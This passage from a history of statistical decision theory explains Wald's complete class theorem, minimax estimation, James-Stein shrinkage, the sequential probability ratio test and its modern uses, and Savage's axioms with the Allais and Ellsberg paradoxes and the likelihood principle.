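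Now take an admissible rule. Any rule that beat it would lie below it, to its left, or both, so the risk set has no other points in that corner. The corner is convex too, and it is always possible to draw a straight line between two convex regions that do not overlap. This line passes through the admissible rule's point, with the corner on one side and the risk set on the other. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the corner. Its equation is therefore

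*u* · (risk for a good batch) + *v* · (risk for a bad batch) = constant,

where neither *u* nor *v* is negative. If we rescale them to add up to 1, they are a prior, and the constant is the rule's Bayes risk. Every other rule lies on the line or beyond it, so none has a smaller Bayes risk for that prior.

The rule of sending batches back at 5 defective items is a Bayes rule for any prior under which between 74 and 92 per cent of batches are good. An inspector who follows this rule acts like someone with such a prior, but he may have found the rule in a manual. The theorem does not show that he has a prior, that he ought to have one, or which one he should choose. Even accepting every batch without inspection is admissible, because no other rule has zero risk for good batches. It is the Bayes rule for someone certain that all batches are good.

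When there are infinitely many states, the theorem needs stronger assumptions. Wald's early versions required the set of parameter values to be compact (for a range of numbers, bounded and including its endpoints). This excludes the ordinary problem of estimating a normal mean that could be any number. The sample mean is admissible there, but it is only a limit of Bayes rules, not a Bayes rule for any prior. If the prior is normal with mean zero and variance *τ*², and there are *n* observations with variance *σ*², the Bayes estimate is the sample mean multiplied by *nτ*²/(*nτ*² + *σ*²), which approaches 1 as *τ*² grows.

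Wald and his successors proved that admissible rules are Bayes rules or limits of Bayes rules in a wide range of problems. Lawrence Brown's version covers estimation problems in which no state rules out any possible data and the loss is strictly convex and grows without limit as the estimate does. In *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) avoid such conditions by allowing priors to give some states an infinitesimal probability, above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. They suspect statisticians abandoned the general problem "mostly out of exhaustion".

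### A minimax estimate for a proportion

A statistician who has no prior must still choose among the many admissible rules that the complete class theorem leaves. Wald considered minimax a reasonable way to choose, but he acknowledged in 1950 that explicit solutions existed for only a few special cases. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, worked out several solutions for squared-error loss. One of the simplest minimax estimates shows why minimax became unpopular.

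Suppose an inspector finds *X* defective items among *n* and wants to estimate the proportion *p*. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, starts from estimates of the form (*X* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), which are the posterior averages for a convenient family of priors. Their risk is

[*np*(1 − *p*) + (*a* − (*a* + *b*)*p*)²] / (*n* + *a* + *b*)².

If *a* and *b* both equal √*n*/2, *p* cancels out of the risk, which is then constant. A Bayes rule with constant risk must be minimax, because a rule with a lower maximum risk would have a lower risk for every *p*, and so a lower Bayes risk.

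For *n* = 100, the minimax estimate is (*X* + 5)/110, with a constant risk of 1/484. The plain proportion *X*/100 has a risk of *p*(1 − *p*)/100, which reaches its maximum of 1/400 when *p* is one half. The minimax estimate has the lower risk when *p* lies between about 0.29 and 0.71, by at most 17 per cent. Outside that range the plain proportion is better, often by a much larger margin. If 10 per cent of the items are defective, the minimax estimate has more than twice the risk of the plain proportion, and if 1 per cent are, it has about 21 times the risk. An inspector using the minimax estimate who found no defects in 100 items would estimate that 4.5 per cent of the batch was defective.

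The prior behind this estimate is also strange. An inspector who plans to inspect 100 items reasons as if he had already examined 10 and found 5 defective. If he plans to inspect 10,000, he must reason as if he had already examined 100 and found 50 defective. Nobody's opinion of a batch depends on how many items he is about to inspect. The result also depends heavily on the loss function. If we divide the squared error by *p*(1 − *p*), so that errors count for more when *p* is near 0 or 1, the plain proportion becomes minimax.

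Savage later defended minimax as a rule for groups whose members cannot agree on a prior. Minimax has lasted best in mathematical work, and Duanmu and colleagues write that minimax rates tend to dominate statistical theory today. A minimax rate is the speed at which the smallest possible maximum risk falls as the sample grows. The two estimates of a proportion both have a maximum risk of roughly 1/(4*n*) in large samples, so they are equally good by this standard. Theorists can therefore use minimax to measure how hard a problem is without recommending the minimax estimate.

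### Stein's discovery and shrinkage

Comparing risks also led to a result that surprised almost everyone. Suppose a statistician has one measurement, *x*ᵢ, of each of *k* unknown means. Each measurement is normal and independent of the others, and all have the same known variance *σ*². The obvious way to estimate each mean is to use its own measurement, which gives a total expected squared error of *kσ*². In 1956 the American statistician Charles Stein proved that this method is inadmissible when there are three or more means. In 1961 he and Willard James published a better one, which multiplies every measurement by

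1 − (*k* − 2)*σ*²/*S*,

where *S* is the sum of the squared measurements. This shrinks all the estimates towards zero.

To see why it works, consider multiplying each measurement by 1 − *c*/*S* for some constant *c*. With three or more means, this changes the total risk by

(*c*² − 2*c*(*k* − 2)*σ*²) · E(1/*S*),

where E stands for the expected value. The change is negative whenever *c* lies between 0 and 2(*k* − 2)*σ*², and James and Stein's choice is the midpoint, where the saving is largest. With only two means, the range of useful values shrinks to nothing. If there are ten means and all are really zero, the total risk falls from 10*σ*² to 2*σ*². If the means are far from zero the saving is tiny, but it never turns into a loss.

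The unshrunk measurements are still minimax. Hoff explains that the James–Stein estimates have the same worst-case risk, but approach it only as the means move infinitely far from zero. The unshrunk measurements are also a limit of Bayes rules, so Stein's result shows that such a limit can be inadmissible.

The best-known demonstration used baseball. In the 1970s the American statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 turns at bat in the 1970 season to predict how each would bat for the rest of it. The overall average was 0.265, and the James–Stein method, adapted to shrink towards that average instead of zero, kept 21 per cent of each player's distance from it. Roberto Clemente's early average of 0.400 became 0.294, and Thurman Munson's 0.178 became 0.247. They went on to bat 0.346 and 0.316. Over all 18 players,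 shrinking the averages reduced the total squared error from 0.077 to 0.022 and gave a closer estimate for 16 of them.

The theorem concerns only the total error across all the players. Shrinking barely helped with Clemente, and someone who cared only about an exceptional player might do better without it. Whether the loss function should add up the players' errors depends on what the estimates are for.

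Shrinkage also has a Bayesian explanation, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets out. If the means vary around zero with variance *τ*², the Bayes estimate multiplies each measurement by 1 − *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²). A statistician who does not know *τ*² can estimate the fraction *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) from the spread of the measurements, and (*k* − 2)*σ*²/*S* gives the right value on average. This approach, known as empirical Bayes, needs no prior opinion about how much the means vary. It also explains why the method worked so well for baseball, where most of the early differences between players were due to luck.

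The James–Stein rule is itself inadmissible. When *S* is very small, the multiplier becomes negative and reverses the sign of every estimate, so replacing negative multipliers with zero lowers the risk. Statisticians are still looking for better versions, as in *Improving the James-Stein estimator via q-number shrinkage* (2026).

Applied researchers usually have to adapt the formula, because their measurements are rarely fully independent or equal in variance. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) does this for experiments that estimate several effects at once. It uses another of Stein's results, a way to estimate a rule's risk from the data without knowing the true means. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) develops a similar method for training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The training compares each answer's reward with an estimate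 of the average reward, and shrinkage makes that estimate more accurate. Both papers justify shrinkage by its lower expected error, so in this area Wald's way of comparing methods does influence which ones people use.

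## The sequential probability ratio test, from 1943 to today

The sequential probability ratio test, Wald's most widely used invention, began with a complaint about wasted ammunition. The US Navy compared two shell designs by firing them in pairs and counting how often each did better. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman, who was a young economist at the time, recalling the usual advice, which was to fix the number of firings, say at 1,000, and call one design superior if it won more than 53 per cent of them. Early in 1943 Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that firing the rest was pointless.

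He was talking to Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Wallis and Friedman guessed that a test allowed to stop early might have the same error rates as an ordinary one and need fewer rounds on average. They could not prove it, so they took the problem to Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) quotes Wallis's account. Wald was unenthusiastic at first, then called to say such tests probably existed but would be less powerful than the existing ones. A day later he called again to say they were more powerful and he knew how to construct them.

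The idea of stopping early predates Wald. Dodge and Romig's inspection plans of 1929 already called for a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. Inspectors also cut tests short on their own judgment, according to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, and the Navy wanted to know when this was justified. Wald had a rule by April 1943. Giocoli notes that the government thought it useful enough to keep from the enemy, so Wald did not publish it until two years later, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

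### How the test works

The sequential probability ratio test decides between two fully specified hypotheses, H₀ and H₁. The user chooses a Type I error rate *α* and a Type II error rate *β*, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Set an upper bound *A* = (1 − *β*)/*α* and a lower bound *B* = *β*/(1 − *α*).
2. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1. After each observation, multiply it by the probability of that observation under H₁ divided by its probability under H₀.
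3. If the ratio reaches *A*, reject H₀. If it falls to *B*, accept H₀. Otherwise take another observation.

With both error rates at 5 per cent, the bounds are 19 and 1/19. For the inspector whose batches are either 10 or 30 per cent defective, each defective item multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and each sound one multiplies it by 7/9. If the first three items are all defective, the ratio is 27 and he sends the batch back. If the first twelve are all sound, it is 0.049 and he accepts the batch. An inspection of fixed size with about the same error rates needs 40 items.

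The bounds come from a short argument. Consider all the samples on which the test stops at the upper bound. Each is at least *A* times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Together they have probability 1 − *β* under H₁ and *α* under H₀, so

1 − *β* ≥ *Aα*, and by the same reasoning at the lower bound, *β* ≤ *B*(1 − *α*).

If the ratio always landed exactly on a bound, both inequalities would be equalities, and solving them gives Wald's formulas. In practice the last observation usually carries the ratio a little past the bound, which tends to make the real error rates lower than the nominal ones. With nominal rates of 5 per cent, neither real rate can exceed 5.3 per cent, and their sum cannot exceed 10 per cent. The bounds are the same whether the data concern shells, light bulbs or blood pressures.

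To find the average number of observations, *N*, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. Let *Z* be the logarithm of the ratio for a single observation. MIT's *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes, proves what is now called Wald's identity: the expected total when the test stops equals E(*N*) · E(*Z*). This is not obvious, because the data determine *N*. But the decision to take, say, the tenth observation depends only on the first nine, so the tenth has its usual average whenever someone takes it. Under H₁ the final total is about log *A* with probability 1 − *β* and about log *B* with probability *β*, which gives

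E(*N*) ≈ [(1 − *β*) log *A* + *β* log *B*] / E(*Z*).

Under H₀ the weights are *α* and 1 − *α* instead, and E(*Z*) is negative.

Now suppose that measurements are normal with variance 1, and that their mean is either 0 or 0.5. Each measurement *x* adds *x*/2 − 1/8 to the total, by the formula in IISc's *Lecture 16*. The average addition is +1/8 if the mean is 0.5 and −1/8 if it is 0. The test stops when the total passes 2.94 or −2.94, the logarithms of 19 and 1/19. The expected size of the final total is 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65, positive if the mean is 0.5 and negative if it is 0, so the test takes an average of about 2.65/(1/8) = 21 observations. A fixed test with the same error rates needs (1.645 + 1.645)²/0.5² = 43.3, which rounds up to 44.

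| True mean | Fixed test | Sequential test, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 21 |
| 1 | 44 | 8 |

The last row is Schuyler's case of a shell that is obviously better than anyone hoped. All the sequential figures are slightly too low because they are calculated without the overshoot at the end of the test. The true average number of observations at a mean of 0 or 0.5 is about 24, with error rates just under 4 per cent.

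The sequential test may not save observations when neither hypothesis is true. If both error rates are set at 0.1 per cent and the true mean is 0.25, it takes about 191 observations on average, against 153 for the fixed test. The length of a single sequential test also has no upper limit. The chance of going past *n* observations shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, but someone with a budget will usually want to set a maximum, which changes the error rates slightly.

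### A proof that needs priors

In 1945 Wald could not show that his test was the best possible. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that it was in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. They showed that no other test whose two error rates are no higher needs fewer observations on average under either H₀ or H₁, even if it takes longer under the other hypothesis.

The theorem is stated only in terms of error rates and sample sizes, but the proof in MIT's *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) also uses a prior and losses, which a frequentist would rather avoid. It gives H₀ a prior probability *p* and assigns a loss of *v* to a wrong rejection, *w* to a wrong acceptance, and *c* to each observation. The expected loss is then *pv* for rejecting at once and (1 − *p*)*w* for accepting at once.

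For any test that takes at least one observation, the expected loss plotted against *p* is a straight line. The lowest expected loss among these tests at each *p* therefore follows the lower edge of a collection of lines, which is a concave curve. Near *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 the curve lies above the loss from deciding at once, since an observation costs money and there is almost nothing left to learn. If the curve falls below that loss anywhere, it does so on a single interval. The best policy is to continue while *p* is inside that interval and stop once it is outside.

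After each observation the user faces the same problem again, with the posterior in place of the prior, and the money already spent no longer matters. The interval is therefore the same at every stage. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, sampling until the posterior leaves this interval means sampling until the likelihood ratio crosses one of two fixed limits. So the best policy for someone with a prior is a sequential probability ratio test.

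The last step removes the prior. For any bounds *A* and *B* on either side of 1, one can find costs that make the test optimal for some *p* as close to 0 as one likes, and other costs that do so for some *p* as close to 1. A rival with no higher error rates loses no more from wrong decisions. As its total expected loss cannot be lower, it must spend at least as much on observations:

*p* · (its extra observations under H₀) + (1 − *p*) · (its extra observations under H₁) ≥ 0.

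As *p* approaches 0, only the observations under H₁ remain, and as it approaches 1, only those under H₀ remain. The average number of observations therefore can't be lower than that of Wald's test under either hypothesis.

In *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Skibinsky (1963) pointed out a gap in Wald and Wolfowitz's original argument. They needed to know that their Bayes rule would eventually stop, but the natural way of showing this already assumed that it was a Bayes rule. Skibinsky and others repaired the proof, and people are still simplifying it. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2025) gives a proof for symmetric yes-or-no data.

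The costs are still implicit in the problem. *A Linear Programming Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2015) treats them as Lagrange multipliers, the costs at which a cost-minimizing user would choose the required error rates. In the example with the normal mean, if the two hypotheses are equally probable and the two errors equally costly, bounds of 19 and 1/19 are best when a mistake costs roughly 200 to 250 times as much as an observation. Someone who asks for 5 per cent error rates acts as if this were so, but does not have to state it.

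### Repeated looks and group-sequential designs

Stopping early with an ordinary significance test raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose that a treatment does nothing, and that a researcher tests for a difference at the 5 per cent level after each fifth of the patients, stopping as soon as the result is significant. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The tests share patients, but a result can still be significant at the second test and not at the fifth, and a researcher who stops at the second never finds this out. The British statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the total risk in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). It is 14 per cent for five tests, and with no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain eventually.

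Wald's test avoids this because its bounds account for every point at which it might stop. (Many Bayesians would say that the reason for stopping is irrelevant to the evidence.) But the test requires someone to check the result after every observation. Medical results can take months to arrive, and the committees that monitor trials meet only a few times. In group-sequential designs, researchers therefore analyse the data after each group of patients, using a stricter threshold each time than they would for a single analysis.

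In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter level every time.

| Number of looks | Error rate if each uses 5% | Pocock's level for each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming suggested in 1979 that the early thresholds should be much stricter than the late ones. With five looks, their levels are about 0.0005, 0.13, 0.8, 2.3 and 4.1 per cent. A trial that runs to the end can then use nearly the ordinary threshold, whereas a final p-value of 3 per cent would not be significant under Pocock's design. To keep 90 per cent power, Pocock's design needs a maximum sample about 21 per cent larger than a fixed trial's, while O'Brien and Fleming's needs only about 3 per cent more. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed the need to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. Their method specifies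 how much of the 5 per cent error rate a trial may have used up by each stage.

These designs give up some of Wald's saving, along with his optimality theorem, to suit the way trials are run. Theorists have since looked for the best designs of this kind. *Optimal Group-Sequential Tests with Groups of Random Size* (2021) uses the same Lagrange multipliers to minimize average cost for given error rates when the group sizes are not known in advance.

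### Factories, chess engines and e-values

Industry took up the original test first. Wald (1945) wrote in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* that the test was most commonly used to accept or reject lots. The US military's reliability handbook, MIL-HDBK-781A, still includes plans based on it, according to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020). These plans save testing time when equipment is very reliable or very unreliable. Hospitals could also use the test. The encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* describes work by David Spiegelhalter and colleagues, who showed that the method could have flagged Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients, well before the police identified him.

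Perhaps the purest surviving example is in computer chess. Volunteers who develop the program Stockfish submit thousands of small changes, most of which make no difference or do harm. Their testing system, Fishtest, plays the changed program against the old one. It runs a sequential probability ratio test between two hypotheses about the gain in playing strength, often only a couple of rating points apart. Both error rates are normally 5 per cent, so the limits on the log-likelihood ratio are −2.94 and 2.94, as in the example above. Bad changes fail quickly, which frees the computers to test others.

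Staff at companies that test two versions of a web page watched the p-values on a dashboard and stopped when they liked the result, which inflated the Type I error rate. In 2015 the testing company Optimizely replaced its fixed-sample tests with a method that Ramesh Johari and colleagues had built on Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Nobody knows beforehand how much a new page will change sales, so there is no single H₁. The method therefore averages the likelihood ratio over many possible effects, with weights that look just like a prior. Badly chosen weights make the test take longer, but its Type I error rate stays below the limit whatever the weights are.

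Since about 2019 statisticians have generalized this idea under the name of e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio qualifies, because

Σ Pr(*x* | H₀) · Pr(*x* | H₁)/Pr(*x* | H₀) = Σ Pr(*x* | H₁) = 1.

One can think of the running e-value as the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if that hypothesis were true. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, when the odds are fair, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game lasts. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis only when the running e-value reaches 20 can therefore check the results after every observation, and stop for any reason, without exceeding a 5 per cent Type I error rate.

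Researchers can also multiply e-values from successive experiments. If one laboratory obtains an e-value of 5, and a second runs a new experiment because that result looked promising and obtains 4, the product, 20, is still a valid e-value. *Safe Testing* (2024), by Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen, develops this idea and extends it to null hypotheses that leave some parameters unknown. This flexibility reduces power. With the normal mean of 0 or 0.5, a researcher who checks continually and gives up after 44 observations will detect the difference about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the fixed test. A researcher who will look only once has no reason to accept this loss of power.

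### Why it spread

The sequential probability ratio test let the Navy fire fewer shells, whereas most of Wald's theory gave statisticians a better justification for what they did or a small improvement in average loss. People with no interest in the foundations of statistics could see the test's benefit immediately and calculate its size beforehand.

The test has been less successful where stopping early brings little benefit. Wojton and colleagues found that the US Defense Department, for which Wald's group had invented the method, underused it in recent testing. Test plans there often set the number of runs and book resources such as the test range long in advance, and scoring one run can take longer than the gap before the next.

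The test also required users to name only two hypotheses and two error rates, which anyone trained on Neyman and Pearson was already doing. Wald's general theory required a loss function, and de Finetti's required a person's own probabilities. The 1948 proof uses both, but an inspector can apply the test without stating either.

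## Savage's axioms and his failed attempt to justify existing methods, 1954 to 1972

Leonard Savage worked with Wald in the wartime Statistical Research Group and thought that Wald's theory and de Finetti's were both incomplete. Wald had no convincing way to choose among admissible rules without a prior. De Finetti's theory supplied the probabilities but gave experimenters no reason for the randomization they routinely used. Giocoli quotes the summary of a 1949 talk in which Savage hoped to unify the two theories. He tried to do so in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

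### States, consequences and acts

In a 1951 review of Wald's work, Savage explained his approach with the problem of whether to carry an umbrella. The states of the world are the relevant possible facts that the person does not know, here rain or no rain. The consequences are what may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to every state. For example, leaving the umbrella at home means getting soaked if it rains and having free hands if it does not.

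An unknown constant, such as the proportion of defective items in a batch, is also a state, so Wald's decision rules count as acts. Savage assumed nothing about probabilities or the value of money. He started only from a person's preferences among acts and proposed seven postulates for them, which Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain one by one. In plain words, they are:

1. The person can rank any two acts (or is indifferent between them), and the rankings never run in a circle.
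2. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states make no difference to the choice between them. This is the sure-thing principle.
3. If one consequence is better than another, it is better in every state that matters to the person.
4. Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
5. The person is not indifferent between all consequences.
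6. One can divide the states so finely that changing an act's consequence in any single part never reverses a strict preference.
7. If every possible consequence of one act is at least as good as a second act taken as a whole, the person does not prefer the second act.

The ban on circular preferences is easy to defend. At a 1959 London seminar, published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), the statistician Cedric Smith imagined a man choosing between strawberries and cream, bread and butter, and stale cheese. If the man's preferences ran in a circle, he could never settle on one, because he would always prefer another.

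The assumption that a person can rank every pair of acts is harder to accept. The ranking must cover choices he has never considered, such as whether to bet on a new drug working or on drawing a red ball from an urn. Giocoli observes that no frequentist could agree to this assumption, because together with the other postulates it commits him to having probabilities for everything.

Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy it now. Pawitan and Lee point out that this example involves only two acts, whereas the postulate compares two pairs of acts, so they use a three-horse race instead.

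| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Bets 1 and 2 pay the same if C wins, and so do bets 3 and 4. Only A and B matter to either choice, so someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must also prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

### From preferences to probabilities

Savage proved that anyone who obeys the postulates acts as if he had a single probability distribution Pr over the states and a utility function U over the consequences. He prefers act *g* to act *f* exactly when

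Σ Pr(*s*) · U(*g*(*s*)) > Σ Pr(*s*) · U(*f*(*s*)),

where the sums run over the states. (The sixth postulate requires infinitely many states, so strictly these are integrals.) Only one probability distribution fits his preferences, and only one set of utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

The probabilities come from choices between bets. Suppose someone can win $100 if event E happens or win it if event F happens, and he chooses F. He must think F more probable, since the bets differ in no other way. By the fourth postulate, he would also choose F if the prize were $200. By the second, he would still choose F if both bets also paid out on a third event that cannot happen together with E or F. His choices therefore rank all events by probability.

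Savage turned the ranking into numbers by using the sixth postulate to divide the states into as many almost equally probable parts as he liked. These parts work like lottery tickets. If a man would rather bet on horse A than on drawing one of the first 30 tickets out of 100, but would switch to the tickets if he were given the first 31, his probability for A is between 30 and 31 per cent. More tickets would narrow this range.

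Utilities can then be measured in the same way. If $0 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1, the utility of $400 to a person is the chance of winning $1,000 that he would consider as good as $400 for certain. A cautious man might say 60 per cent. Unlike de Finetti, Savage therefore did not need to keep the stakes small.

To find out which event people thought more probable, Savage preferred to ask how they would choose in a precisely described situation. He did not want to ask them directly, because their answers might have nothing to do with how they would act, and he thought that watching their real choices would take too much time and money.

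### Small worlds

Taken literally, the theory treats a person's whole life as one act, chosen at the start with every eventuality in mind. Savage admitted that this was far-fetched, writing in the 1954 book that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess this way. He therefore applied the theory to "small worlds", simplified problems that include only a few of the distinctions a person could make.

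Every consequence in a small world is an act in a larger one. In one of Savage's examples, a man can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. Owning the convertible is a consequence in this small world, but in the larger world it is a gamble on the weather, the repair bills and much else.

This can distort the probabilities. Suppose the man considers a dry summer and a wet one equally probable, and can win the convertible by betting on either. He would bet on the dry summer because he would enjoy the car more then, and an observer would wrongly conclude that he thinks a dry summer more probable. If every prize were worth more in dry weather to the same degree, his choices could satisfy all seven postulates and nobody would notice the mistake. Savage thought such cases were unlikely to mislead anyone, but conceded that he could not give a workable test for them.

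### The choices of Allais and Ellsberg

At a meeting in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two choices. The choices are easiest to compare as bets on a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
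| IV | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Most people prefer I to II, because they do not want to risk a certain fortune. They also prefer IV to III, because a 10 per cent chance of winning feels much like an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. No utility function can explain them. If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring I to II means that

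0.11 · U($500,000) > 0.10 · U($2,500,000),

and preferring IV to III means the opposite.

Savage made the usual choices. He later rewrote the problem as a lottery, saw that only the first 11 tickets mattered, and switched from IV to III. He wrote that this had "corrected an error". He regarded his postulates as a standard for checking one's choices, like the rules of logic, and did not think people's hasty mistakes counted against the postulates.

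Pawitan and Lee ask why Savage changed his second choice instead of his first, since the principle requires only that the two agree. They also suggest that people who violate the principle are imagining two separate lotteries. If both bets depend on the same draw, holding I and IV together pays the same as holding II and III, whichever ticket wins. But someone who values certainty may value bet I less once he also holds a risky one, which weakens this defence. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argued that Savage could not set aside the evidence about how people choose, because his own case for the postulates relied on assumptions that experiments had refuted.

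The American analyst Daniel Ellsberg (1961) found a violation that concerned probabilities directly. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The bets are the same as those on the three horses, with red, black and yellow in place of A, B and C. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know how many balls are red. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. The first choice implies that red is more probable than black, and the second that black is more probable than red. These choices again violate the sure-thing principle, and no single probability distribution fits both.

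In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia (2021) studied Savage's letters about this case. Ellsberg reported that Savage deliberately broke his own postulates when he faced the urns in 1958, and Savage never denied it, even in private. In 1962 Ellsberg sent him his thesis, which he described as a 400-page letter meant to change Savage's mind. Savage did not answer in print. His letters show he was willing to consider different axioms if his critics could state them formally, which neither Ellsberg nor his ally William Fellner had done. Economists adopted the theory anyway, although Savage had written it for statisticians.

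### A compromise between opinions

Savage set out to find a better justification for the methods statisticians already taught, not to change them. He said at the London seminar that he had expected subjective probability to provide that justification. The first seven chapters of his book developed the theory of choice, and most of the rest was meant to show that ordinary estimates, tests and intervals also made sense for people with personal probabilities.

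The theory told a single person what to do, but scientists and juries have to reach decisions together, and their members' probabilities may differ. Savage therefore turned Wald's minimax rule into a rule for groups. He assumed that the members want the same things but have different opinions. Each member works out the expected value of a proposed act by his own probabilities and compares it with the act he thinks best. The difference is his loss. The group then chooses the act *f* that makes the largest loss of any member as small as possible:

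min over *f* of max over *j* of L(*f*; *j*),

where L(*f*; *j*) is the loss to member *j*.

For example, suppose a producer and a buyer must agree on a rule for the batches that are either 10 or 30 per cent defective. They share the costs, which are again £1,000 for sending back a good batch and £2,000 for accepting a bad one. The producer thinks six batches in seven are good, and the buyer thinks half are.

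| Send the batch back at | Producer's expected cost | Buyer's expected cost | Producer's loss | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 defective items | £145 | £174 | £40 | £0 |
| 5 defective items | £105 | £259 | £0 | £86 |
| 4 (68% of the time) or 5 (32%), at random | £132 | £201 | £27 | £27 |

The random rule is the group minimax solution, and both members give up the same amount. Savage thought this often happened and considered it a sign of fairness. The example also gives a reason for randomizing, which de Finetti's theory had lacked.

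Suppose the group is so varied that, for every state, some member is certain that it is the true one. That member's loss is the regret in that state, the amount by which the chosen act falls short of the best act available there. A member with a more divided opinion can't lose more than the largest of these regrets. The group rule then becomes an ordinary minimax rule, which a statistician can apply without asking anyone for a probability. Savage hoped this would justify frequentist methods as compromises among people who had priors.

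Savage had some success in justifying single estimates but none with confidence intervals. A person who has to act on an estimate must choose one value, and Savage concluded that an interval around it could satisfy only "idle curiosity". The book ends with the chapter on intervals and has no concluding remarks. The minimax rule also gave poor answers in simple problems, such as estimating a proportion. In 1961 Savage called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

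In the preface to the second edition, published in 1972 after his death, Savage went further and admitted that the book had shown that the justification was impossible. He wrote that only Freud could explain how such a "rash and unfulfilled promise" had survived so many revisions. *Rethinking the Foundations of Statistics* (1999) attributes the failure to a conflict of principle, since significance tests and confidence levels agree with Bayesian theory only approximately and by accident.

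### Red-eyed flies and the likelihood principle

By the time Savage spoke in London in July 1959, he wanted statisticians to change their methods. He later wrote, "I came to take Bayesian statistics seriously only through recognition of the likelihood principle." According to this principle, the likelihood contains all the evidence an experiment provides about the parameter, so two results with proportional likelihoods support the same conclusions.

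Savage's example was a sample of 100 flies, 6 of them with red eyes. The experimenter may have decided beforehand to examine 100 flies, or to continue until he found the sixth with red eyes. If *p* is the proportion of red-eyed flies in the population, the likelihood is proportional to

*p*⁶ · (1 − *p*)⁹⁴

either way. The constant in front differs, but it cancels in Bayes's theorem, so anyone with a prior reaches the same posterior.

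Many frequentist methods give different answers in the two cases. An estimate is unbiased if its average over repeated experiments equals the true value. The unbiased estimate of *p* is 6/100 if the experimenter fixed the sample size, and 5/99 if he stopped at the sixth red-eyed fly. Savage himself had published on unbiased estimates for experiments of the second kind. The British statistician Maurice Bartlett replied that unbiasedness was unimportant, which was reasonable here because the two estimates differ by only 0.0095.

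The difference is harder to dismiss for significance tests. Suppose a researcher who suspects that a coin favours heads gets 9 heads and 3 tails. If he planned 12 tosses, the p-value is the chance of 9 or more heads from a fair coin, which is 299/4,096 or 0.073. If he planned to stop at the third tail, it is the chance of 9 or more heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most 2 tails, so the p-value is 67/2,048 or 0.033. The result is significant at the 5 per cent level only under the second plan, although the tosses are the same. The likelihoods under the two plans are 220 · *p*⁹(1 − *p*)³ and 55 · *p*⁹(1 − *p*)³, where *p* is now the chance of heads, and differ only by a factor of four.

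This ruled out Savage's 1954 plan to justify existing methods. With any given prior, the conclusion about the coin is the same under both stopping rules, so no prior can justify a method that gives a different conclusion under each. Anyone who accepted Savage's postulates and used Bayes's theorem had to give up p-values as measures of evidence, along with unbiasedness and confidence levels.

In a 1958 address reprinted in *Leonard J Savage*, Savage credited the principle to Fisher and the British statistician George Barnard, who had reached it without subjective probability. When Barnard told him in 1952 that stopping rules were irrelevant, Savage thought it a scandal that anyone in the profession could say something so obviously wrong. By 1959 he was so convinced that Barnard was right that he could hardly believe anyone still resisted the idea.

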